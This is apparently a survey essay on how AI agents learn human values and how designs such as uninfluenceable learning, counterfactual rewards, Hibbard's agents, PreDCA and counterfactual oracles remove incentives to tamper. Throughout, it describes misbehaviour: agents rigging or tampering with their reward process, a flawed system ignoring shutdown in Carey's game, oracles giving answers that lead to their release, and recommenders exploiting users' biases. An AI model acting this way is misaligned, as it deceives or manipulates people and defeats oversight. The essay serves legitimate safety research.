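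The ghost post also gives a practical reason to require uninfluenceability, the stronger property. Without it, the process is unriggable only if the two kinds of disagreement between the parents happen to be exactly equally likely. If the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks she is 80% likely to say "banker", while the father remains at 50%, they are no longer equally likely, and the child can gain by asking the mother. A ghost's diary would shift the odds for both parents equally. Since any capable agent will come across new information, a process that is unriggable only by coincidence is unlikely to stay unriggable.

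### The same choices in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid. A pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) is one step north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) is one step south, the father is one step west, and the mother is two steps east. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent gives each goal a probability of one half until it asks a parent.

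They trained a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, whether or not it goes there. They treated the counterfactual agent's goal as the correct one and used it to calculate the true rewards below.

| What the agent expects | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
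|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both answers are predictable and differ, the standard agent walks to the mother and back before taking the money. It already knows what she will say, but the rule makes it a banker only after she says it. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and saves four steps.

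The behaviour is worse when both parents would say "doctor". Asking would leave the standard agent with a goal worth at most 1, so it doesn't ask. It takes the money and credits itself with half of the banker's 10 points. Measured by the goal either parent would have given it, the agent achieves nothing and loses 0.1.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then collects the wrong object. These errors happen because the agent is free to choose the nearer parent. It isn't pushing toward an easier career, since the process is unriggable here.

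This last comparison depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If Armstrong and colleagues had treated the father's answer as correct instead, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The counterfactual construction prevents the agent from influencing its goal, but someone still has to choose the right goal.

### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions that illustrate the construction. If people tell a new agent to maximise the reward function on a note that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what the note contains. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. The third instruction is to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained an hour from now if nobody had turned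 the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but it gains nothing by doing so, because that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

An agent cannot steer what it learns from a fixed record of human values, because the record was made before the agent acted. The same is true of the AI researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal to learn human values before the agent starts to act. A third option is for the agent to learn what people would want if it left them to themselves. The agent cannot steer this either, and it has the advantage that it can include values people would have come to hold later.

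To apply the idea to any learning process, the designer chooses a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing or going to ask the mother. In each possible environment μ, the right reward function is the one that the original process would have arrived at under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

This fits the definition of an uninfluenceable process. The agent's real actions can help it work out which environment it is in, but they do not appear in the formula for the goal. Counterfactual oracles, which answer questions as if nobody will read the answer, use a version of the same method.

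Armstrong and colleagues also found a purely algebraic way to make a process unriggable, by adding a correction to the reward function after every action. But the corrected goal can be, for example, 1.5R − 0.5R′, which rewards the agent for doing badly on R′. The counterfactual version only mixes goals that the original process could have produced.

Both remedies need a great deal of preparation. Designers have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent cannot satisfy the words in an unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get most of the process right in advance. This is a serious drawback, because the main attraction of learning from people was that they could correct mistakes along the way.

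### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The conditions so far require probabilities for every history, which nobody has for a real system. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) used a method that needs only a map of what can affect what, called a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent has the information at the arrow's start when it decides.

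An agent can have an incentive to control something, X, only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions to X and on from X to a reward. Everitt and colleagues proved this rule in *Agent Incentives* for situations with a single decision, which can include the choice of an entire policy. They define an agent as having this incentive if its expected score would differ if it could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects, so mere side effects don't count.

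A diagram without such a chain rules out the incentive, but finding a chain shows only that the incentive is possible, because an arrow allows an effect without guaranteeing one. The diagram also does not measure how strong the incentive is, and it can make a dangerous design look safe if it omits an arrow that should be there. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies what an agent has an incentive to do without measuring whether the agent's behaviour responds to that incentive.

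When a system learns a reward model from feedback while it acts, the chain is easy to find. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew this arrangement with two sets of arrows into the feedback, one from people's preferences and one from the agent's past behaviour. Because the feedback trains the reward model, this creates the chain

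action → feedback → reward

alongside the one that designers want, which runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward.

In an example from the 2021 paper, an agent on a grid is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. Visiting the user corrects this. The grid also has two squares where the agent can switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises its reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects everything.

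### Learning about preferences directly

One way to break the chain is to base the reward on the person's actual preferences and use feedback only as evidence about them. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, in which a person and an AI system share one reward function but only the person knows what it is. The reward depends directly on the person's preferences, which the agent cannot alter in this model. Feedback affects the reward only by changing what the agent decides to do.

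This works as intended under three assumptions, and each can fail in ordinary life:

- Feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions. Public ratings break this assumption, because they also sway other customers.
- Feedback carries information about the person's preferences and nothing else that is useful for predicting events. But people act on their preferences, so learning what someone wants usually also helps to predict what will happen.
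- The reward does not depend on the feedback itself. Consent is an exception. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* considers an AI system that may operate on a patient only if the patient agrees. The patient's "yes" is then part of the goal, and the system has a reason to obtain it.

If all three hold, the only reason left for the agent to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

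A deeper difficulty is that, to infer preferences from behaviour, the agent must know how likely a person with given preferences would be to act as observed. It cannot learn this from data, because it never observes the preferences themselves, so the designer has to supply a rule. The usual rule assumes that people tend to pick better options but sometimes make mistakes, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for feedback the agent has tampered with, which need not resemble anyone's reasonable choices.

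The post about updating assumptions shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose an AI system works out that a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being given some. If the system assumes that people know their own reward function, it has to find one that explains both facts. One perfect fit is a reward function that favours heroin for people who were forced to take it before anyone asked them. Under that reward function, the best policy is to force heroin on the person. The system reaches this conclusion without rigging anything, by updating correctly from a bad assumption.

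Rohin Shah, whose comments had prompted the post, replied that he had claimed only that an agent playing an assistance game optimally won't rig the learning process relative to its own prior. He said the prior and the update rule could still lead to bad behaviour, and he agreed that updating on the assumption that people are rational would be very strange and probably unsafe. The two positions are compatible, because an uninfluenceable agent can't steer what it learns but will still learn the wrong values if its designer gives it the wrong rule for interpreting people.

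Direct learning also assumes that there is a fact for the agent to discover about what people want. One commenter on an early post, *uninfluenceable agents*, suggested that people's ultimate values don't exist at the outset because people construct them by reflecting over time. Another answered that the values must already be implicit in how a person's mind works, or the person would have no reason to care how the reflection turned out. The most useful suggestion was to separate everyday preferences, such as wanting to have a nice time now, from preferences about the distant future. Everyday preferences probably exist in a form that a system could learn, but most people's views on the long-run future are probably too vague to act on.

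### Asking what people would have said

A counterfactual reward function is another way to stop an agent from steering what it learns. The agent maximises the reward function that people would have supplied if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues draw two copies of the world, one with the agent's real actions and one with the harmless policy. The reward function comes from the second copy and is applied to what happens in the first, so the agent's real actions cannot influence the reward function used to evaluate them.

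The three assumptions still apply, with the reward function that people actually supply replacing feedback. The designer no longer needs a theory of how preferences produce behaviour, but must also assume that the agent can learn about the process by which people form and supply reward functions, and that this process works the same way in both copies of the world. The agent can then study how people respond to different events and predict what they would have asked for. This makes the goal a prediction about human behaviour, which is easier to test than a claim about someone's true preferences. This approach also avoids the dispute over whether people's values exist yet, since the harmless policy could leave people time to reflect.

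The prediction gets harder as time passes. A system used by millions of people for ten years would have to estimate what they would want in a world without it, and the more that world differs from the real one, the less evidence the real one provides about it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that both kinds of uninfluenceable learning can require a lot of computation.

### The incentive to find out more

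Neither design removes every reason to act on people. Even when every causal chain from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can still gain by making that variable more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses the example of a fitness tracker to distinguish this incentive from one for direct control. The agent has an incentive to intervene on the step count or the tracker's firmware for better information, and on the user's physical activity for control.

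An incentive to learn what people want is usually welcome, because it leads a system to ask them. But the system may ask too forcefully, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences faster. An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't rule this out, because it stops the agent from choosing the answer but doesn't limit the methods the agent uses to get one.

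The incentive can even lead an agent to hide information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied assistants that share a person's goals completely, in settings where neither side sees everything. They found that the best assistant sometimes withholds information it could share without penalty. If the person decides only by immediate results, the assistant may hide something because the person's choice without it reveals a preference. For example, a shopping assistant might hide customer ratings to learn how much a shopper cares about price.

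Emmons and colleagues proved that this incentive disappears if the person plays the game optimally or has a separate way to tell the assistant what they want. People can't realistically be expected to play optimally, but it is easy to give them a way to state their preferences. Doing so would not stop an assistant from withholding information for other reasons, such as sparing an error-prone person a confusing choice.

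### When a real correction has no effect

An agent that treats feedback as evidence will disregard feedback it considers uninformative. This is useful when the feedback is mistaken or someone has tampered with it, but dangerous when the agent's own assumptions are wrong, because those assumptions determine which corrections it accepts.

Carey (2017) built a small game to show this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The AI system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, with even odds, depending on the person's preferences. The person knows which and advises the system. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system counts the −50 as +54.

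In 5% of cases, the error occurs and the person has the preference under which the risky action loses points. The system then takes that action whatever the person advises, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. All the other cases together can raise it by at most 1.9 points, so the person loses on average however well they play. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system calculates a higher expected score from ignoring it.

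Programming the system to obey shutdown without weighing it as evidence helps. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one, which yields an average of 0.9 points. But the losses return if the system can find a path on which the shutdown instruction isn't available.

Carey argues that people want a shutdown button precisely for cases in which the designers have made a mistake, so a guarantee that assumes no mistakes is of little use. *Human Control* (2023) proved that an agent of this kind obeys shutdown requests under four conditions. Two of these are that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. These are demanding conditions for a system that talks to the public.

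A counterfactual reward function can fail to reflect people's corrections even if the agent makes no errors. Suppose a household robot keeps knocking over vases while it cleans, and its owner tells it to be careful with them. If the robot had stayed switched off, the owner would never have thought to mention vases. The counterfactual reward function therefore omits the instruction, and the robot has no reason to follow it. Many of the corrections people most need to make are reactions to what a system has just done, and a goal based on what people would have said in the system's absence leaves them out.

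Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial solution. The agent learns through an uninfluenceable process, which people can replace at any time, but it plans as if they never will, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a replacement. If the learning goes wrong, people can switch to a process that outputs the reward function they currently supply. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a related design, in which the agent works out the best action for an imagined world and performs it in the real one. People can revise its reward function through a terminal, and planning in the imagined world suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate them as they do so.

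An agent that ignores the possibility of replacement also has no reason to guard against a bad replacement. It would do nothing to protect its learning process from accidents, and it would accept a change from an intruder as readily as one from its owner.

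## Learning values only from behaviour recorded before deployment

An agent cannot influence evidence that people produced before it acted. Designers who want this protection still have to decide what to hold fixed, and the deployed system behaves differently depending on their choice.

### What a designer can hold fixed

Suppose a company closes its record of Alice's messages, purchases and ratings on 1 January and releases an assistant the next day. The company can fix the data, so that the assistant learns about her preferences only from the record. It can fix the rule for inferring what she wants from the data, or the resulting estimate, which is the reward model. It can also leave all of these open and fix only what the assistant is trying to learn, which is what Alice wanted on 1 January.

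A company can make one of these choices without the others. If it fixes only the data, its engineers may notice in March that their rule mistook politeness for approval, run a better rule on the same record and get a different reward model. Fixing only the rule gives no protection. The child choosing between two careers followed the same rule throughout but could still pick a career by picking which parent to ask. Fixing the reward model stops later drift, but it doesn't help if the evidence came from people an earlier version of the assistant had already influenced.

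The difference between closed data and a fixed past fact matters most here. Suppose that in March the assistant finds a letter from December in which Alice explains that she bought those crisps for her nephew. With closed data, the assistant has to ignore the letter. If its target is what Alice wanted on 1 January, it can read the letter, ask her about it and revise its estimate. This learning is still uninfluenceable, because nothing the assistant does in March can change what Alice wanted in January. But it has to treat her answers in March as evidence about January, because if it adopted whatever she says now, it would have a reason to influence what she says.

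### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) shows how a closed record could guide an agent that acts in the world. It divides the work between an agent that only observes and an agent that acts. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a fuller version of the design.

Hibbard starts from the evidence that people are bad at describing their own values. In one experiment he cites, men chose between photographs of two women, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many then explained why they preferred the photograph they had been handed. Hibbard therefore wants a machine to learn values statistically, much as translation programs improved once they learned from large samples of real language instead of linguists' rules. However, an AI system powerful enough to learn values well isn't safe until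 it has learned them.

His answer is to let the observing agent do nothing except build a model. It watches people for a period that the designers choose, which produces a history h. It then reports the program q that best explains this history:

best model = the q that maximises P(h | q) × prior(q)

where shorter programs have a higher prior. The resulting program is a simulation of the world, including the people in it.

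Hibbard's Proposition 7.1 is that the observing agent will report this model accurately and take no other unintended action. The proof is that the quantity being maximised depends only on h and q, and h is complete before the agent makes its report, so a false report can't raise the score. The agent also makes no predictions about what people will do with the report, so it can't choose a report for its effects. Hibbard concedes that the result may seem obvious, but it rules out the danger that a system rewarded for accurate modelling will make people more predictable to make them easier to model.

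The proposition covers only the observing agent, not the other AI systems the design relies on. To learn how people respond to an AI system, the observing agent needs a history in which some AI system acts. Hibbard supplies this with many surrogate agents, each of which talks to only one person so that none of them can build a model of society. The 2012 paper describes them as safe and of human-level ability. The design therefore assumes that someone can already build safe human-level AI, and the record it learns from includes conversations in which those systems may have influenced people.

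The acting agent takes over once the model is ready. It predicts the futures its actions could lead to and scores each one using ratings from 0 to 1 given by the simulated people. In Hibbard's first version of the formula, the raters are the people living in the predicted future, which gives the agent an incentive to alter them. Hibbard points out that his 2001 proposal to reward AI for signs of happiness in faces and voices had the same flaw.

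He fixes it by changing the date of the evaluators. The people who rate the future are now the simulated people as they were at the cutoff. Take Bob, the user whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and suppose the ratings come out like this:

| | Bob as he would be in that future | Bob at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Convert Bob | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The agent converts Bob if it judges outcomes by his future values, but leaves him alone if it uses his values at the cutoff. Hibbard also fixes the list of people at the cutoff, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by creating people who are easy to please.

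Bob, as he was at the cutoff, has never seen the future he is supposed to rate. Hibbard's solution is to run two connected copies of the simulation. One is set at the end of the imagined future. The other is set at the cutoff, where Bob explores that future through interactive pictures and sound before rating it. The agent combines everyone's ratings with a formula that gives more weight to raising low ratings than to raising high ones.

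Under Proposition 7.1, the observing agent has no reason to distort the model while learning it, and the change of evaluators removes the acting agent's reason to alter people so that they rate its results more highly. Neither guarantees that the simulated people are accurate, or that a brief tour of a future is enough to judge it by. Hibbard accepts that seeing a future is less reliable than living in it, but expects that people on the whole would give catastrophes low ratings. He also says that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe. He would replace the evaluators over time, because he thinks the agent must periodically relearn people's values as they change.

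### Reading preferences from the state of a room

The state of a place can serve as a record of human values, even without observed choices. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been arranging a place to suit themselves long before a robot arrives. In their main example, the owner of a household robot asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase on the way. The vase is still whole although she has been walking around the room for some time, which suggests that she has been taking care not to break it.

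The robot works this out by considering the possible pasts. For each reward function the owner might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that would have ended in the room as it now stands:

P(present state | reward function) = the sum of P(past | reward function) over all pasts that lead to the present state

It then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely, allowing for its prior. Like most such methods, it assumes that the owner sometimes makes mistakes, but rarely when much depends on the choice. If the vase would still be whole in 98% of a careful owner's possible pasts and 40% of an indifferent owner's, then finding it whole raises the probability that she is careful from 50% to about 71%. The robot learns much less from the carpet, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

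Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three alternatives. One robot followed only the stated instruction, another was penalized for any change to the room, and a third was penalized for making situations unreachable.

| Task | Instruction only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
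| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train powered, as instructed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Keep the train powered, uninstructed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from the owner's usual path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery tasks, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The robot that learned preferences from the room inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, because one battery was already gone and the train was still running.

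The robot's failure with the distant vase is more instructive. The robot knew where the owner had started and where she was going, and no sensible route would have taken her near that vase. The unbroken vase was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. When the researchers instead told the robot that she could have started anywhere, some of the routes it considered she might have taken passed close to the vase, and the robot avoided it.

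The robot also has to assume how long the owner has been acting. It can infer very little if it assumes too short a time, and if it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but misjudges what she wants done. For example, if she picked two apples and the robot assumes she had been acting for a hundred steps, it will infer that she wasn't very keen on apples.

The robot gets a lot of help in these tests. It is given an exact model of how the world works, programmers have chosen the features that might matter, and the worlds are small enough to list every possible state. Shah and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the idea, and it is a good one. They also point out a kind of preference the method would miss. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the robot would not infer that they want it.

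The initial state is a fixed record only if the robot reads it before acting. A robot that breaks a vase and then repeats the inference on the changed room would find evidence that the owner doesn't mind broken vases. The same problem arises if another machine arranged the room before the robot arrived, unless the robot can separate that machine's effects from the owner's. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the initial state as a choice among the states the person could have left behind, which gives it the same mathematical form as the rewards and punishments a person gives. This should make the initial state easier to combine with other evidence, but the robot still has to attribute the choice to the right person.

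### PreDCA and the people who came before

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), in which an AI system would work out for itself which people to serve and serve them as they were before it could influence them.

The system considers many hypotheses about the universe. Under each hypothesis, it looks for programs running in the universe, counting human minds as programs, and picks out those that act as agents. An agent is a precursor if it could have prevented the AI system from existing by behaving differently. For example, the engineer who switched the system on is a precursor because she could have left it off. Someone whose existence depends on what the system does can't be a precursor. The system then tries to distinguish human precursors from animals, earlier AI systems and anything more exotic, and pursues a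 combination of the humans' goals.

"Everyone who could have prevented this" may cover a large number of people, including many who died long ago. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 account, describes a later version that looks for a particular user. For example, the system might start up in a room where one person can see everything on its screen and it can observe that person through a camera. The system identifies this person as its user because the two affect each other quickly and directly, which is true of no other agent soon after the system starts. It discards any hypothesis that yields no user or more than one.

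The same causal analysis identifies when the system began to influence the user. Only the user as they were before that moment counts, so the system gains nothing by changing them afterwards. Although this target is fixed in the past, the system can keep gathering data about it indefinitely. It learns how that earlier user would respond to situations, including ones they had never met, which covers far more than a list of their past actions.

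Nobody has built such a system. Kosoy describes the proposal as informal, and its mathematical foundations are unfinished. To decide whether a program is running, the system checks whether the universe would look different if the program had produced a different result. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* describes a case where this test fails. One program searches for a proof that a mathematical theory is consistent and another for a proof that it is inconsistent, so at most one can succeed. If only one of them is running, changing the result of the other would still change the universe, so the test counts both as running. The critique also argues that the method may be unable to separate people's values from the biases and quirks of their civilisation. This objection applies to any design that takes its values from people at a single date, but PreDCA is more exposed to it because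 it depends so heavily on getting one inference right.

### How this compares with ordinary training

Most developers use the much simpler recipe that Lambert describes, with a reward model fitted to a closed set of comparisons. This resembles Hibbard's design in that the learning from people comes first and the action follows. But the two fix different things, as do the others:

| Design | What stays fixed | What the system can still learn about people's values |
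|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's agents, without his periodic updates | The model of people and the date of the evaluators | Nothing new |
| Inference from the initial state | One snapshot of the world | More only if its model of how the world works improves |
| PreDCA | Who the user was before the system's influence | Anything that bears on that |
| Reward model trained on a closed dataset | The comparisons and the scores fitted to them | Nothing new |

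Ordinary training includes no representation of what people wanted on a given date, and the assistant learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as Meta's model did when it produced farewells that users didn't want. An assistant that treated the reward model's score as evidence of what users wanted could in principle have discounted those mistakes.

Hibbard's acting agent faces a similar hazard. It uses a model of people to rate each possible future, and a search through a very large number of futures will tend to find some that the simulated people rate too highly. Keeping the evaluators fixed prevents the agent from changing their standards, but the agent can still find cases where the model misrepresents the people it simulates.

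Ordinary training has the practical advantage that the reward model usually plays no part after the assistant is released, so the assistant has no live score to interfere with. But the assistant also has nothing to consult in situations the training didn't cover, so it relies on whatever habits it acquired.

### Could the system tamper with the record?

Even after a company declares a record closed, a capable system might be able to reach the computer that stores it and change the record. Whether the system would gain by doing so depends on how the designer defined its goal. If the goal is to maximise whatever score the stored file produces, the system does best by replacing the file with one that gives everything the highest possible score. If the goal is instead to do what people wanted at the cutoff, replacing the file doesn't help the system and destroys good evidence of what they wanted.

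*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses the general problem using Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that seeks reward through its observations will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists, because it can then see a perfect reward at every step, whatever is happening outside.

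Hibbard's remedy is to calculate the score from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares how they really are, he would avoid anything that gave him a false picture of them. Such an agent learns its model from its own actions as well as its observations, so it can account for having switched on the box. Hibbard supports the remedy with two worked examples but acknowledges that they don't prove it works for agents in general.

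The agent might also rewrite its own goal, or the part of itself that interprets the record. Hibbard proves that an ideal agent won't choose to do this, because it judges every possible change by its current goal. The proof assumes that the outside world can affect the agent only through its observations, that the agent has enough computing power to calculate everything exactly, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. A real system runs on hardware that other people and programs can reach, and it can only approximate these calculations. Hibbard treats both as serious problems in the next part of the book.

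The weakest point may be how the system interprets the record. Companies can protect the file fairly well by keeping copies out of the system's reach and comparing them, but it is harder to check that the system interprets it as they intended. In Hibbard's design, the simulated Bob rates a future after exploring it through software that the acting agent supplies. In the equations, that software is part of the definition of the score, so the agent has no reason to make the future look better than it is. A practical version would involve shortcuts, and if the training that improves the agent's results also adjusts the software, the agent could end up persuading the simulated Bob, even though it can no longer gain by persuading the real one.

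### What behaviour leaves open

All these designs infer what people want from what they do or say, and a perfect record would not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in a simple framework. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy π:

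p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. If Alice eats crisps every night, she may love crisps and be good at getting what she wants, or she may equally well hate them and be reliably bad at getting what she wants.

The usual response to such puzzles is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. Three of them are:

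- Alice wants exactly one thing, which is to do whatever she in fact does, and she succeeds every time.
- Alice wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever her preferences were.
- Alice wants the opposite of everything she does, and fails every time.

A sensible account of Alice, with real preferences and recognisable human weaknesses, takes longer to write down than any of these. Every sensible account also has an about equally simple reverse, in which she has the opposite preferences and the opposite planner. Without further assumptions, whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function that fits Alice's behaviour makes the policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

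This result assumes that the observer already knows how Alice would act in every situation, so collecting more data can't help. A normative assumption can help, because it is a premise about what people want or how they reason that the data alone can't supply. One example in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Most people would accept these without noticing that they are assumptions.

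People interpret one another tolerably well, and they agree often enough to show that they share many assumptions. This gives some reason to think values can be inferred from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together in a simple grid world. A few actions often fit several explanations, but the program could still reproduce the range of explanations that people gave. However, the designer supplied the list of possible biases, and a complete list for real life would be very long.

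The designs above all contain such premises. Hibbard accepts a simulated person's rating of a future as what that person values. Shah and colleagues assume that the owner usually picks the better action. Kosoy's method gives each possible goal U a weight:

weight of U = 2^(−length of U) / (share of random policies that serve U at least as well as the person's own)

where the length is that of the shortest program that describes U, in bits. If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the person, U gains a factor of 1,024, which makes up for ten bits of extra length.

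This formula handles the absurd explanations of Alice fairly well. If she wants nothing, every random policy does equally well and the explanation gains nothing. If she wants the opposite of what she does, almost every random policy does better than hers. The goal of doing exactly what she does fits perfectly, but describing it takes about as many bits as describing Alice. Over a long enough series of choices, though, the perfect fit could outweigh the length of the description. Some doubt that people have such goals at all. Kosoy replies that asking whether an AI system is "aligned" presupposes that people have more or less well-defined values. This seems a fair defence of looking for values, but it doesn't tell a designer which premises to use.

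Learning about people's mistakes is also risky, because a system that knows someone's weaknesses can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picked one of 1,000 videos each day and earned a point whenever the user watched to the end. Users got value only from videos that matched their preferences, but their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, also kept them watching. A system that knew both got its videos watched about 77% of the time but left users worse off, with an average value of −2.4 per video compared with doing something else. A system that chose the best video for the user got its videos watched 46% of the time, with an average value of +3.

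The harm came from the recommender's goal of getting people to watch what it recommended. The result still matters for Hibbard's design, in which the observing agent gives the acting agent a detailed simulation of how everyone behaves. If the acting agent's goal is slightly wrong, the simulation will leave it well equipped to manipulate the people who might want to correct it.

### When nobody can ask a further question

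Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish the ambiguity caused by human irrationality from two milder kinds. One is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which action is best. The other arises when the observer hasn't seen the person in enough different situations, and here more observation does help. With closed data, this second ambiguity becomes permanent. For example, the owner never had a reason to go near the distant vase, so a robot limited to her past movements can't learn her preferences about it.

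Shah and colleagues suggest that when the preferences a robot has inferred conflict with its owner's instruction, the robot might tell her about the conflict and ask what she wants. Similarly, Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to need to try out some normative assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. They warn that this has to be largely finished before the system becomes powerful, because until the assumptions are revised its goals are wrong, and it may resist having them corrected. With a closed record, engineers can test revised assumptions on the old data but not on new behaviour.

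An agent that aims at a past fact can still ask the user about it, which is the main argument for fixing the fact while letting the agent keep gathering data. But the agent won't necessarily accept correction. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats willingness to accept correction as a separate property, which Kosoy doubts anyone can define well, and PreDCA doesn't aim for it. Once the system is confident that it has identified the user's goals, it will defer to the user only as far as those goals require.

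The answers also become harder to use with time. If the assistant asks Alice in March what she wanted in January, she may not remember, and talking to the assistant since then may have changed what she does remember. To learn reliably from her reply, the assistant has to estimate its own effect on her and correct for it. An assistant that learns only from data recorded before deployment doesn't need to make this correction, which is an advantage if its designers can't check whether it would do so honestly.

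## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

A record that closed before deployment contains nothing recent. Developers can get recent evidence, while limiting the system's influence on it, by hiding some of the system's answers from everyone and watching what happens in those cases. Researchers developed this idea for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions.

Oracles still influence the world, because people read their answers and act on them. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may cause the bank to fail. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called performative. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can score well either by forecasting what would have happened anyway or by giving an answer that makes itself true.

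### Hiding answers at random

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from their control, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle with an ordinary reward for accuracy would then give that answer. Operators could remove this incentive by switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would also have no reason to answer well.

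Their counterfactual oracle gets round this by earning reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. In most cases the operators then shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came.

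The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the average outcome it expects. A common one is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 scores −4 either way, while an answer of 8 scores −16 or 0, which averages −8.

Published answers always earn zero, so the choice of answer makes a difference to the reward only when nobody reads it. The best answer is

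o = E(F | E)

the expected outcome given that an erasure occurs. In that case the answer can't affect F, and the oracle has nothing to gain from a manipulative or self-fulfilling one. Since it answers before anyone knows whether an erasure will occur, the people who do get to read an answer receive the same forecast.

The oracle must not be able to influence the random draw. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer scores zero at best and usually less, so an oracle with that influence would gain by getting every answer published.

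### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the first company earns 25, the next 24, and so on down to 0. A published forecast sways investors and customers, and then

actual profit = 0.7 × profit without a forecast + 0.6 × forecast

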